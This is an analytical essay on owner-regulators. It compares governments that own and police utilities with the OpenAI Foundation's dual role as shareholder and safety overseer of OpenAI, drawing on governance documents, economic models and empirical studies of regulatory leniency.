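# Governments that own the firms they regulate, as an analogue for foundations that own shares in AI labs

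## What is an owner-regulator, and which AI-lab foundations are one?

From 1974 to 1989, ten regional water authorities in England and Wales ran the public sewage works and also policed pollution in the rivers those works emptied into. When a treatment plant fouled a river, the authority that owned the plant also had the power to prosecute. Parliament ended this arrangement in 1989 by giving river policing to a new National Rivers Authority, and the government sold the water and sewage businesses to private investors.

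An owner is a person or body that holds a share of a firm's equity and gains when the firm earns more or its shares rise. A regulator is a body that can set or enforce the rules a firm must follow. It can refuse a permit, inspect, fine, or order the firm to stop. An owner-regulator is both for the same firm. The water authorities fit this definition, and so does a ministry that holds a power company's shares and also licenses its plants.

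Governments mostly own firms as state-owned enterprises, companies that a government owns wholly or controls through its shares. Many electricity suppliers, water utilities and banks are state-owned enterprises, as are national oil companies, which produce a country's oil and gas.

Owner-regulators are accused of regulatory leniency, which means responding more weakly to a violation or risk than they would if another firm were responsible. They may skip an inspection, leave a breach unfined, or impose a smaller fine than a private firm would pay. A regulator that seldom fines a public utility may be overseeing a well-run utility, so to show leniency a researcher has to compare responses to the same violation at firms with different owners. Owners have several possible motives for leniency, the most obvious being that a fine on their own firm costs them money, but some have reasons to be harsher.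 The standard remedy is separation, which means that one body owns the firm and another regulates it, and neither answers to the other.

### Three arrangements that often pass for one

Complaints that a government "regulates itself" cover three arrangements, which differ in how separate the regulator is from the government's financial interest. In the least separate, a single body owns and regulates, as the water authorities did, so an official there can let a breach pass without anyone else's agreement.

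More commonly, a government divides the jobs of owner and regulator between two of its bodies. The US federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electricity producer, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforces air-pollution law against its power stations. The Chinese state controls many of the companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, and a state commission punishes listed companies for fraud. The enforcing agency does not collect the firm's profits, but its head and the firm's managers ultimately report to the same people.

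In the loosest arrangement, one government regulates a firm that another government owns. In the United States, for example, state agencies enforce drinking-water standards on city-owned waterworks. The state earns nothing from the city's water bills, so any leniency must have another cause, such as politics between the two governments.

Most of the evidence on public owners comes from cases where separate bodies of one government own and regulate the firms, or where one government regulates firms owned by a government below it. This is probably because researchers measuring leniency need public and private firms under the same enforcer, plus a long record of inspections and penalties. They can get both for American utilities and Chinese listed companies, but neither for a body that polices only its own plants. The OpenAI Foundation has a tighter form, in which one body holds both the shares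 and the power to block a product, so results from the looser forms apply to it only by inference. The tighter form may bring more leniency, but a single body can also correct its own firm from within and has less need of fines, so a thin record of penalties might not indicate leniency.

### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring, known as the recapitalization, that turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Its control of OpenAI Group and its stake in the company have separate legal bases.

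At the recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), put the Foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion in January 2026. The Foundation declared a larger total in its tax filing for the end of 2025, with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

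The stake has grown since. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that follows the restructuring, valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. By December OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Macedonian news site Denar, in *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. Twenty-six per cent of that would be $325 billion. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen, since each funding round creates new shares for new investors, though its rights to more shares would raise it. The stake seems to have been worth more than $200 billion in December 2026. These figures are based on what private investors will pay, because OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to do so in 2027, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*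 (2026).

This wealth exists to pay for grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, has defended the arrangement by arguing that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit will have for philanthropy, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. So far the giving is small compared with the stake. The nonprofit made $7.5 million of grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of the latter in one December round for community groups. Inside Philanthropy (2026) counted another $9.5 million from the same fund in June 2026 and $50 million planned for later in the year. *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the Foundation intended to spend far more that year, $1 billion, partly on the life sciences and partly on protecting society from AI risks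 such as biological threats.

A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the assets in the tax filing. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, which here would mean more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity, not a private foundation. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization. The classification affects the conflict of interest as well as the grantees, because a 5% minimum would push the Foundation to sell shares every year. Without that minimum, it can keep almost its whole fortune in the company it oversees. Eyes on OpenAI, another coalition of critics, has urged it to diversify in case AI valuations fall.

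### What it controls, and why 26% is the wrong measure

In an ordinary company a 26% shareholder has roughly 26% of the votes, and some press reports have read the Foundation's position that way. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. The signed documents show otherwise. Under the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI concluded with the California Attorney General (2025), control rests on a special class of share, Class N common stock. So long as the Foundation holds that stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), announced the same terms. (Both texts attach the word "sole" to appointment and leave it off removal, so other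 shareholders may have some part in removing a director.)

The Class N stock also carries vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create any other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for one class of stock, so new investors cannot easily outvote the Foundation however much they invest.

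The memorandum has no clause that makes control depend on a minimum holding of ordinary shares. Critics of the restructuring read it the same way. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) warned investors that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board.

The Foundation can police OpenAI more precisely through its board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI, than by appointing directors. The committee reviews how the company develops and releases models, and OpenAI committed to give it a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require mitigations, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power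 makes the Foundation a regulator in the sense defined above, although its rules bind only one firm and its authority doesn't come from a statute.

Critics doubt that the Foundation uses the power. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This was slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, though he was back within days. Better evidence about the committee came in May 2026, when its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He is an interested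 witness, and the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed, but his testimony is evidence that the committee has used its power.

Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests the opposite. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. Not For Private Gain, which reported both exchanges, also found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so without staff they depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them.

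### The attorneys general's conditions

Two state attorneys general had a say in the recapitalization. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Both officials pressed it to change the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to the revised version in return for commitments from OpenAI.

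The most important one requires the directors of OpenAI Group, on safety and security matters, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee must stay with the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company, though he may observe the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one more Foundation director had to be someone without a seat on the company's board.

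Other commitments concern resources and supervision:

- The company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and services that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each. The company's own compliance officer delivers it, together with outside counsel.
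- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

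The notice clause gives California time to react to a change, but the memorandum contains no express veto. An attorney general who opposed a change would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

None of this separates the owner from the regulator, because the committee that can stop a release is a committee of the board that holds the shares. The attorneys general put a little distance between the committee and the company's board, and otherwise relied on the rule about what directors may consider. It is hard for an outsider to check whether directors follow that rule, since a director thinking of the mission and one thinking of the share price can cast the same vote. The rule also applies only to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers, as Not For Private Gain complained.

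### Who sits on the boards

The distance between the Foundation and the company is small because their boards have nearly the same members. In January 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are OpenAI customers, large enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

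On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced its second director without a company seat. Paul Christiano would join the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also works on alignment. He is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal avoids one conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses an experienced evaluator for work on every lab's models.

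In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

Christiano's appointment brought the number of Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board to two out of eleven. The other nine also owe duties to the company that the Foundation oversees, whereas a government minister who owns and regulates a power company does not usually sit on its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, accepted that the appointment met the requirement but called it the bare minimum. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, and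 Christiano was a newcomer, but the critics did not press the point.

### Sorting the AI cases

Among the charities and trusts around AI labs, an owner-regulator is one that both holds a stake in a lab and has power over what the lab does. The OpenAI Foundation is an owner-regulator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not, because its trustees choose members of the company's board but hold no equity in it. Donor foundations that hold lab shares are not owner-regulators either, because they have no power over the lab. Charities may come to hold such shares now that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

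The OpenAI Foundation could change its category, because its ordinary shares and its Class N stock are separate holdings. If it sold the ordinary shares and kept the Class N stock, it would be in the same position as Anthropic's trust. The memorandum also allows its board to give up the Class N stock and keep the ordinary shares, which would make the foundation another donor with shares in a lab.

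## Why would an owner go easy on its own firm, or be harder on it?

Suppose a town owns its power station and the town council enforces the limits on the station's smoke. If the station breaks the limits, the council can fine it, shut it until the managers repair the filters, or do nothing. The council would have the same choices if private investors owned the station, but the town's ownership changes how each choice affects the council.

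### Lost revenue, and fines that go in a circle

While the station is shut down, the town earns nothing from its electricity and still has to pay the staff and lenders. Any council would weigh the harm to the public, such as cold houses and higher bills, but a council that owns the station also bears the lost earnings, which would otherwise fall on shareholders. If the station's surplus pays for schools, a shutdown also hurts parents and teachers, who vote in council elections.

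A fine has a different effect, because the owner receives the money. If the town owns the whole station and fines it $10 million, the money moves from the station's account to the town's. The town is no poorer, so the fine gives it no reason to repair the filters. The fine may still hurt the managers if the council holds them to a budget, but the council can refill the budget the next year. Konisky and Teodoro make a related point in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, that a fine on a public agency penalizes the same public that the regulator serves.

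Partial ownership weakens this argument. If the town held 60% of the station, a $10 million fine would reduce the value of its stake by $6 million and bring in $10 million, so the town would gain $4 million at the other shareholders' expense. (It would gain less, or lose money, if investors took the fine as bad news and the firm's value fell by more than $10 million, which sometimes happens.) A part-owner may therefore have little financial reason to avoid fines but a strong one to avoid shutdowns, since nobody receives the revenue lost in a shutdown. This matters for the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee acts by delaying releases, not by issuing fines.

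In the United States the law has sometimes blocked fines on government bodies. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001), a study of public bodies as polluters, describes a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court held that states could not fine the federal government for past breaches of the laws on water pollution and hazardous waste, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Congress removed the immunity for hazardous waste later that year. In 1999, after a penalty on an Army base in Alaska angered the state's senator, Ted Stevens, he put a clause into the defence budget that barred the Defense Department from paying any environmental penalty without Congress's specific approval. President Clinton said he was "troubled" by the clause, and ordered the military to ask for that approval at once. The episode shows an owner stepping in to decide whether its own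 agency pays a penalty, although an army is not a firm.

### Going over the regulator's head

In 1977 the political scientist James Q. Wilson and his co-author Patricia Rachal published an essay called *Can the government regulate itself?* Critics of bureaucracy usually complained about red tape and inefficiency, but Wilson and Rachal thought it might matter more how one government agency gets another to change its behaviour. Even efficient agencies that are open to change might fail at this.

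Wilson and Rachal's answer to the title's question was pessimistic. As Konisky and Teodoro report the argument, a public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups who help it seek an exemption easily and with a good chance of success. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They therefore advised people who want more government regulation that they may need to leave the day-to-day running of things in private hands.

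The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer, bypassed its regulator in this way in the 1970s, when it was building the Tellico Dam. The Endangered Species Act protected the snail darter, a small fish living in the stretch of river the dam would flood, and opponents sued in February 1976. According to an account on the Cato Institute's website, TVA answered that the dam was more than half finished when the Act took effect and that Congress had voted new money for it every year since 1967, so Congress could not have meant the Act to stop it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, but Congress, acting as TVA's owner, then passed an exemption for the dam.

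Konisky and Teodoro model this kind of episode as a calculation that the regulator makes before it acts. The regulator penalizes a violation when the damage from tolerating it would outweigh the burden of penalizing it. The damage is to the policy, and they assume it is the same whoever commits the violation. The burden includes the effort of imposing the penalty and the risk that a court or legislature overturns it, which would waste that effort and leave the violation in place.

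A made-up example shows how much the second part can matter. Suppose a regulator bears a burden of 100 if it tolerates a violation and 60 if it imposes a penalty. If a private firm has a one-in-ten chance of overturning the penalty, the expected burden of penalizing it is 60 plus a tenth of 100, or 70, so the regulator imposes the penalty. If a public body has an even chance, the expected burden is 60 plus 50, or 110, so the regulator tolerates the violation. The regulator is lenient because the penalty is too likely to be overturned, without having any money in the public body or any fondness for its managers.

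Sometimes a regulator cannot take another part of its own government to court. The Supreme Court accepted in 1949 that one part of the federal government could sue another. But Davies and Probst explain that since the Reagan administration the Justice Department, which acts as lawyer for most federal agencies, has refused to bring such suits on the grounds that the president alone settles disputes inside the executive branch. Tucker (2005), in *The Manacled Octopus*, describes the same position on Superfund, the law that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot independently enforce that law in federal court against other federal agencies. In principle the doctrine also helps the EPA, because an agency that receives an administrative order from it cannot contest the order in court either. Some officials nonetheless told Davies and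 Probst that the lack of a final sanction left the EPA "toothless".

These appeals need at least two bodies, one to regulate and another to overrule it. When a single body owns and regulates the firm, the managers have nobody higher to appeal to. They can still make the same case to the board that holds the shares, but outsiders may never learn if the board gives way.

### A firm that cannot close

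A regulator can back up its fines on a private firm with the threat of taking away its licence. In the usual theory of regulation, carrying out that threat does society little harm, because a new firm that is willing to follow the rules replaces the old one. But a town with only one waterworks has no replacement ready. Konisky and Teodoro give the extreme example of the US Navy, which the EPA could hardly threaten to put out of business over an environmental violation. Private monopolies share some of this protection, although a state can force a private water company to sell to a new owner without interrupting the water supply. A forced sale is a much weaker remedy when the state already owns the company.

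A firm has a soft budget constraint when its managers expect somebody, usually the state, to make up any shortfall. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied loss-making firms in socialist economies, coined the term and later surveyed the research on it with Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). Under a hard budget constraint, a firm must cover its costs from its own income or close. Managers who count on a rescue have less reason to avoid losses. The owner might like to promise never to rescue them, but once the losses have happened, a rescue often costs less than a closure, and the managers know this, so they don't fully believe the promise.

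Somebody else covers such a firm's fines, as they do its other losses. The town's station pays its $10 million fine, runs short of cash, and asks the council for $10 million. This can happen even if a wholly independent regulator imposed the fine. The regulator may then stop issuing fines because they don't work, and a researcher who counts penalties will mistake this for leniency.

A soft budget can also help safety. A private company close to bankruptcy may put off repairs in order to survive, while a public one can ask its owner for the money. Whether it gets the money is a political matter, and Konisky and Teodoro think that this is where public bodies do badly. In their account any firm or agency complies when complying costs less than the expected cost of a violation. The filters themselves cost the same for everyone. A private utility can pass the expense on to customers, or take it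 to the commission that sets its prices, but a public manager must persuade elected officials to raise bills or taxes. The public manager also risks less by breaking the rule, because a penalty is less likely, an appeal is more likely to succeed, and the agency has no share price to fall. They therefore expect two things of public bodies: more violations, and a smaller chance of a severe penalty for each. (They test both on American air-pollution and drinking-water records.)

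A lack of money is not always the main obstacle for public polluters, however. In 1995 a federal working group estimated that cleaning up the government's own Superfund sites would cost between $234 billion and $389 billion over 75 years, mostly at former nuclear weapons plants. Davies and Probst, who had studied the weapons clean-up in detail, concluded that a lack of will and poor management held it back more than a shortage of funding, though they thought more money would have helped a little. This fits Kornai's account better than Konisky and Teodoro's, since it suggests that managers felt little pressure to finish the job whatever their budget.

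### Regulators and managers as colleagues

Davies and Probst also interviewed federal officials, several of whom said "we" or "us" when they spoke about another agency. Few had ever worked in business, so private companies were foreign and often hostile to them, while the managers of federal plants had careers much like their own. Davies and Probst suspected that this affected how officials behaved, but thought that probably nobody would ever know how much. Konisky and Teodoro list this sympathy among the things that discourage a regulator from penalizing a public agency, along with the regulator's reliance on some of those agencies for services.

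Sympathy is the hardest of these mechanisms to test, and it is easy to overstate. Regulators and private managers also get to know each other and move into each other's jobs, which people who study regulation have long worried about. Sympathy sets government-owned firms apart only if it is stronger there.

### Reasons to be harder

A council that owns a power station does not have to run it for profit, which is where most of the case for public ownership starts. The people who breathe the smoke also elect the council. A private owner in another city hears about the smoke only if somebody sues or a regulator calls.

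The economic version of this argument comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which uses prisons as its example. A government wants a prison run well but cannot write a contract that covers everything this involves. It can own the prison and employ a manager, or it can hire a private contractor who controls the building. In either case, the manager can put effort into two kinds of new idea that the contract does not mention. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, for example because the prison hires fewer or cheaper guards. Effort *i* on improving the service raises quality by *β(i)*, net of the improvement's cost.

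Ownership settles who must agree to a change. A private contractor can cut costs without asking anybody. A publicly employed manager needs the government's consent, and so the two of them bargain over the net gain. This leads to three different conditions for how much effort goes into cutting costs, where the prime mark means the gain or loss from a little more effort:

- For society, the best level is where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. The last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the damage to quality.
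- A private contractor stops where *c′(e) = 1*. The damage to quality has dropped out, so the contractor cuts too much.
- A public manager stops where *(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1*, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the manager is to replace. The damage counts again, but the manager keeps at most half of the gain and so makes too few cuts.

Suppose a cut would save $10 million, lower the value of the service by $9 million and take $4 million worth of the manager's effort. Society would lose $3 million, but the contractor would make the cut because it would gain $6 million. The public manager would not, because they would get at most half of the $1 million left after subtracting the lost value from the saving. Now suppose the cut would lower the value of the service by only $1 million and take $5 million worth of effort. Society would gain $4 million, and the contractor would again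 make the cut. The public manager still would not, because they would get at most $4.5 million for $5 million worth of effort.

In Hart and colleagues' model, private ownership always gives lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower. A private contractor has at least as strong an incentive as a public employee to improve the service, because the contractor is harder to replace. Public ownership is clearly better only when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or public staff have good reasons to look for them. Hart and colleagues thought that private provision arguably gave both lower costs and higher quality in most cases.

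They also noted that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract, which extends the result from prisons to regulated firms. A private owner of a dangerous plant can follow the letter of the safety rules and save money on anything the rules don't cover. A public owner who cares about the neighbours would refuse some of those savings.

That conclusion depends on the owner's motives. In the main model, the government's official wants only what is good for society. Hart and colleagues also consider corrupt politicians, who privatize too much because selling brings them larger bribes, and politicians who do favours for unions, who privatize too little. They do not consider an official who wants the firm's revenue. Such an official would agree to some harmful cuts for the same reason a private owner makes them.

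An owner can also see more than an outside regulator can. Zeng's *State Ownership and Regulatory Costs* uses this to explain why the Chinese state has sold most of its factories but kept most of its water utilities. To regulate a private water company's prices, officials must work out what it costs to supply water, including salaries and wear on equipment, and the company gains by exaggerating all of it. If the state owns the company, the two have much the same interests, and the state can cut the link between staff pay and profits so that staff have less to gain from padding the accounts. Pricing mistakes also matter less, because a price that is too high works like a tax, and the state can cover one that is too low with a subsidy.

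Zeng weighs these savings against the familiar costs of state ownership, such as soft budgets and weak incentives, and expects state firms to survive where regulation is hardest. The argument is about prices more than safety, but it should apply to any hazard that managers can hide. It also points to a limit in Konisky and Teodoro's theory. They assume that the regulator has complete information about who is complying, which leaves out the main advantage an owner could have, better information about its own firm.

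Finally, an owner can give orders, whereas an outside regulator usually has to show that a firm broke a rule and then defend the penalty on appeal. The council can tell the station's managers to replace the filters merely because it is uneasy about them, and replace the managers if they refuse. Governments may not manage this in practice. Davies and Probst observed that a president can give federal agencies orders but does so sparingly, because each order hurts the president politically, and that agencies are very good at resisting.

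### Putting both sides into one model

A simple model can show how an owner weighs its revenue against its concern for the public. The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and is not taken from published work. *H* is the expected harm from an activity, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. *D* is the harm to the public from halting the activity, which for the power station means cold houses and more expensive electricity. Halting also lowers the value of the firm by *V*.

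- An independent regulator halts the activity when *H > D*.
- An owner-regulator halts it when *H > D + w·s·V*. Here *s* is the owner's share of the firm, and *w* is the weight that it puts on its own lost revenue compared with harm to the public.
- A private owner whom nobody regulates halts it when its liability share times *H* exceeds *V*. The liability share is the part of the harm that it expects the courts to make it pay for.

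For the town's station, let *D* be $200 million and *V* be $400 million. The town owns all of it, so *s* is 1, and the council counts a dollar of its own lost revenue as 25 cents of public harm, so *w* is 0.25. A private owner's liability share is 0.3. The independent regulator halts the station when expected harm exceeds $200 million, the owner-regulator when it exceeds $300 million, and the unregulated private owner when it exceeds about $1,333 million.

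| Expected harm ($ million) | Independent regulator | Owner-regulator | Unregulated private owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | allows | allows | allows |
| 250 | halts | allows | allows |
| 350 | halts | halts | allows |
| 1,400 | halts | halts | halts |

At $250 million the council looks lax, because an independent regulator would have stopped the station. At $350 million it looks responsible next to a private owner, who would expect to pay $105 million in damages but would lose $400 million by stopping. The council has the same motives in both rows, so whether it seems lenient depends on who would otherwise be in charge. It is fair to hold an owner-regulator to the $200 million standard in a country with capable regulators, but where the law is weak, the realistic alternative may be closer to the last column.

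The private owner's threshold can be even higher for catastrophes, because a firm cannot pay out more than it is worth. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage and the firm is worth $1 billion, the victims can collect at most a tenth of their losses, so the liability share is at most 0.1, however strict the courts are.

The gap between the owner-regulator and the independent regulator is *w·s·V*, here $100 million. A council that owned only a quarter of the station but weighed its own revenue as heavily as public harm would have the same gap, so a small stake does not by itself make an owner impartial. The gap also grows with the value of the firm. If *V* doubled to $800 million while *D* stayed the same, the owner-regulator's threshold would rise from $300 million to $400 million, even if the council's priorities did not change. *w* can also be negative. A council that wanted to be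 seen punishing its own station might halt it below $200 million. Davies and Probst mention an old idea that government should set an example, which the president's Council of Economic Advisers put in writing in 1966, but they doubted that the public of their own day cared much about this.

All of this assumes that everyone knows *H*. If managers hide 40% of the harm from the independent regulator, it halts only when 0.6 × *H* exceeds $200 million, meaning *H* is above about $333 million. An owner-regulator that sees all the harm still halts at $300 million, so it is now stricter. With these numbers, the independent regulator does better only if it sees more than two-thirds of what the owner sees. The first thing to ask about any real owner-regulator is how much it sees, since an owner that relies on the managers' own reports has no such advantage.

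The model also overstates how willing an independent regulator would be to halt the town's station. Suppose that halting it starts a political fight, which the regulator counts as a $40 million loss, and that the council gets the decision overturned half the time. The regulator then halts the station only if half of *H − D* is more than $40 million, so its threshold is $280 million. Taking regulation away from the council has lowered the threshold by only $20 million, and most of the leniency remains as long as the council can overrule the regulator.

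## Do public utilities break more rules and get punished less?

Konisky and Teodoro expected public bodies to break more rules than private firms, and regulators to punish them less severely. They tested both predictions on American records of air pollution and drinking water, where cities, states and private companies run the same kinds of plant under the same federal laws. Their results support the first prediction better than the second, and other researchers have found more complicated results for both.

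### The records and the regressions

The air-pollution records come from the Environmental Protection Agency and cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. Konisky and Teodoro chose these two industries because they have the most public facilities among large polluters, and because comparing public and private hospitals is fairer than comparing a town's incinerator with a company's aluminium smelter. The drinking-water records cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

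For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro recorded whether a facility was out of compliance at any point in a year (about 11% of the time) and whether it was a high-priority violator (about 5%). A high-priority violator is failing a core duty such as staying within a pollution limit, often persistently. For water, they counted health violations and monitoring violations. A utility commits a health violation if its water exceeds the limit for a contaminant or if it fails to apply a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation if it skips tests, reports late or fails to give customers information the law requires. The average utility had 0.15 health violations and 0.69 monitoring violations a year.

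Their model of compliance is:

*V(i,t) = α + β₁G(i) + β₂F(i) + β₃P(i,t−1) + β₄V(i,t−1) + year + state + error*

*V(i,t)* is the violation record of facility *i* in year *t*, and *G* is 1 if a government owns the facility and 0 if a private firm does, so β₁ measures the gap in violations between public and private facilities. *F* stands for other features of the facility, *P* for what regulators did to it the year before, and *V(i,t−1)* for its violations the year before. The year terms control for changes in national policy, and the state terms control for lasting differences between states, such as how strict their agencies are.

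For power plants and hospitals, *F* includes the facility's industry and whether it is a major source of pollution. For water utilities, it includes the population served, a rough measure of age, whether the water comes from underground, and whether the utility buys it from a wholesaler. Every regression also controls for race, poverty, income and unemployment in the surrounding county, since poorer places may have both more public hospitals and less money for repairs.

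The enforcement model has much the same form, but its outcome is a penalty instead of a violation, and it covers only facilities that had broken a rule that year. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give β₁ and the ratio *e* raised to the power β₁. This is a ratio of expected numbers of violations in the two rows that count violations, and an odds ratio in the other rows.

| Outcome | β₁ (standard error) | Public-to-private ratio | Gap as published |
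|---|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance | 0.14 (0.07) | 1.15 | 9% more likely |
| Air: high-priority violator | 0.25 (0.07) | 1.28 | 20% more likely |
| Water: health violations | 0.48 (0.13) | 1.62 | 14% more |
| Water: monitoring violations | 0.55 (0.11) | 1.73 | 29% more |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | −0.01 (0.10) | 0.99 | 1% less likely |
| Air: fine after a violation | −0.30 (0.09) | 0.74 | 20% less likely |
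| Water: formal action after a violation | −0.25 (0.19) | 0.78 | 3% less likely |

### More violations, by a small margin

All four gaps in compliance are statistically significant, which roughly means that β₁ is at least twice its standard error. The gaps for power plants and hospitals are small in absolute terms. A public facility was about one percentage point more likely to be out of compliance in a given year, and about one point more likely to be a high-priority violator. The published 9% and 20% are that one-point gap divided by the average rates of 11% and 5%, respectively.

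Konisky and Teodoro's regression coefficient implies that a public water utility has about 62% more health violations than a similar private one. Their published comparison makes the gap look smaller. They estimated that a typical public utility in Colorado, the median state for violations, had 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, but they compared this with the average for all utilities, which is much higher than a typical Colorado utility's own figure. Even so, 0.02 more a year is one extra violation every fifty years.

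The result for air pollution depends on the choice of industries. When Konisky and Teodoro reran the regressions on every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, the gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how much public and private facilities vary, which is reasonable, but it means that the finding applies to power plants and hospitals, not to public polluters in general. The controls for power plants also leave out fuel and age, and an old coal plant can break an air-pollution law in more ways than a new gas plant. If cities happened to own more of one kind than private companies did, the difference would show up in the regressions as an effect of ownership.

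### Fewer fines, but about as many sanctions

Only one of the three enforcement results is clear. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about five percentage points less likely to be fined than private ones, a reduction of roughly 20%. They were just as likely to receive some sanction, a category that runs from warning letters to court-approved settlements.

This could be leniency, or regulators may be choosing the tool that works, since an order to install filters doesn't leave the public paying a penalty as a fine does. Orders are a weaker response only if they change behaviour less than fines do, and we can't tell that from these data. Konisky and Teodoro didn't measure the size of fines, although they cite a 1999 study by Evan Ringquist and Craig Emmert that found courts imposed lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. Konisky and Teodoro's regressions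 control for whether a facility was a high-priority violator the year before, but not for how serious the current breach was, so regulators may have fined public violators less often because their breaches did less harm.

The odds of formal action against a public water utility were 22% lower than against a private one, and the odds of a fine on a public power plant or hospital were 26% lower, so the two gaps are about the same size. The water gap looks much smaller when reported as 3% against 20% for fines, but those figures are in different units. The 3% appears to be a drop of three percentage points, not a drop relative to a baseline. The water estimate is less precise, however. With a p-value of .18, the data are consistent with odds anywhere from 46% lower to 13% higher.

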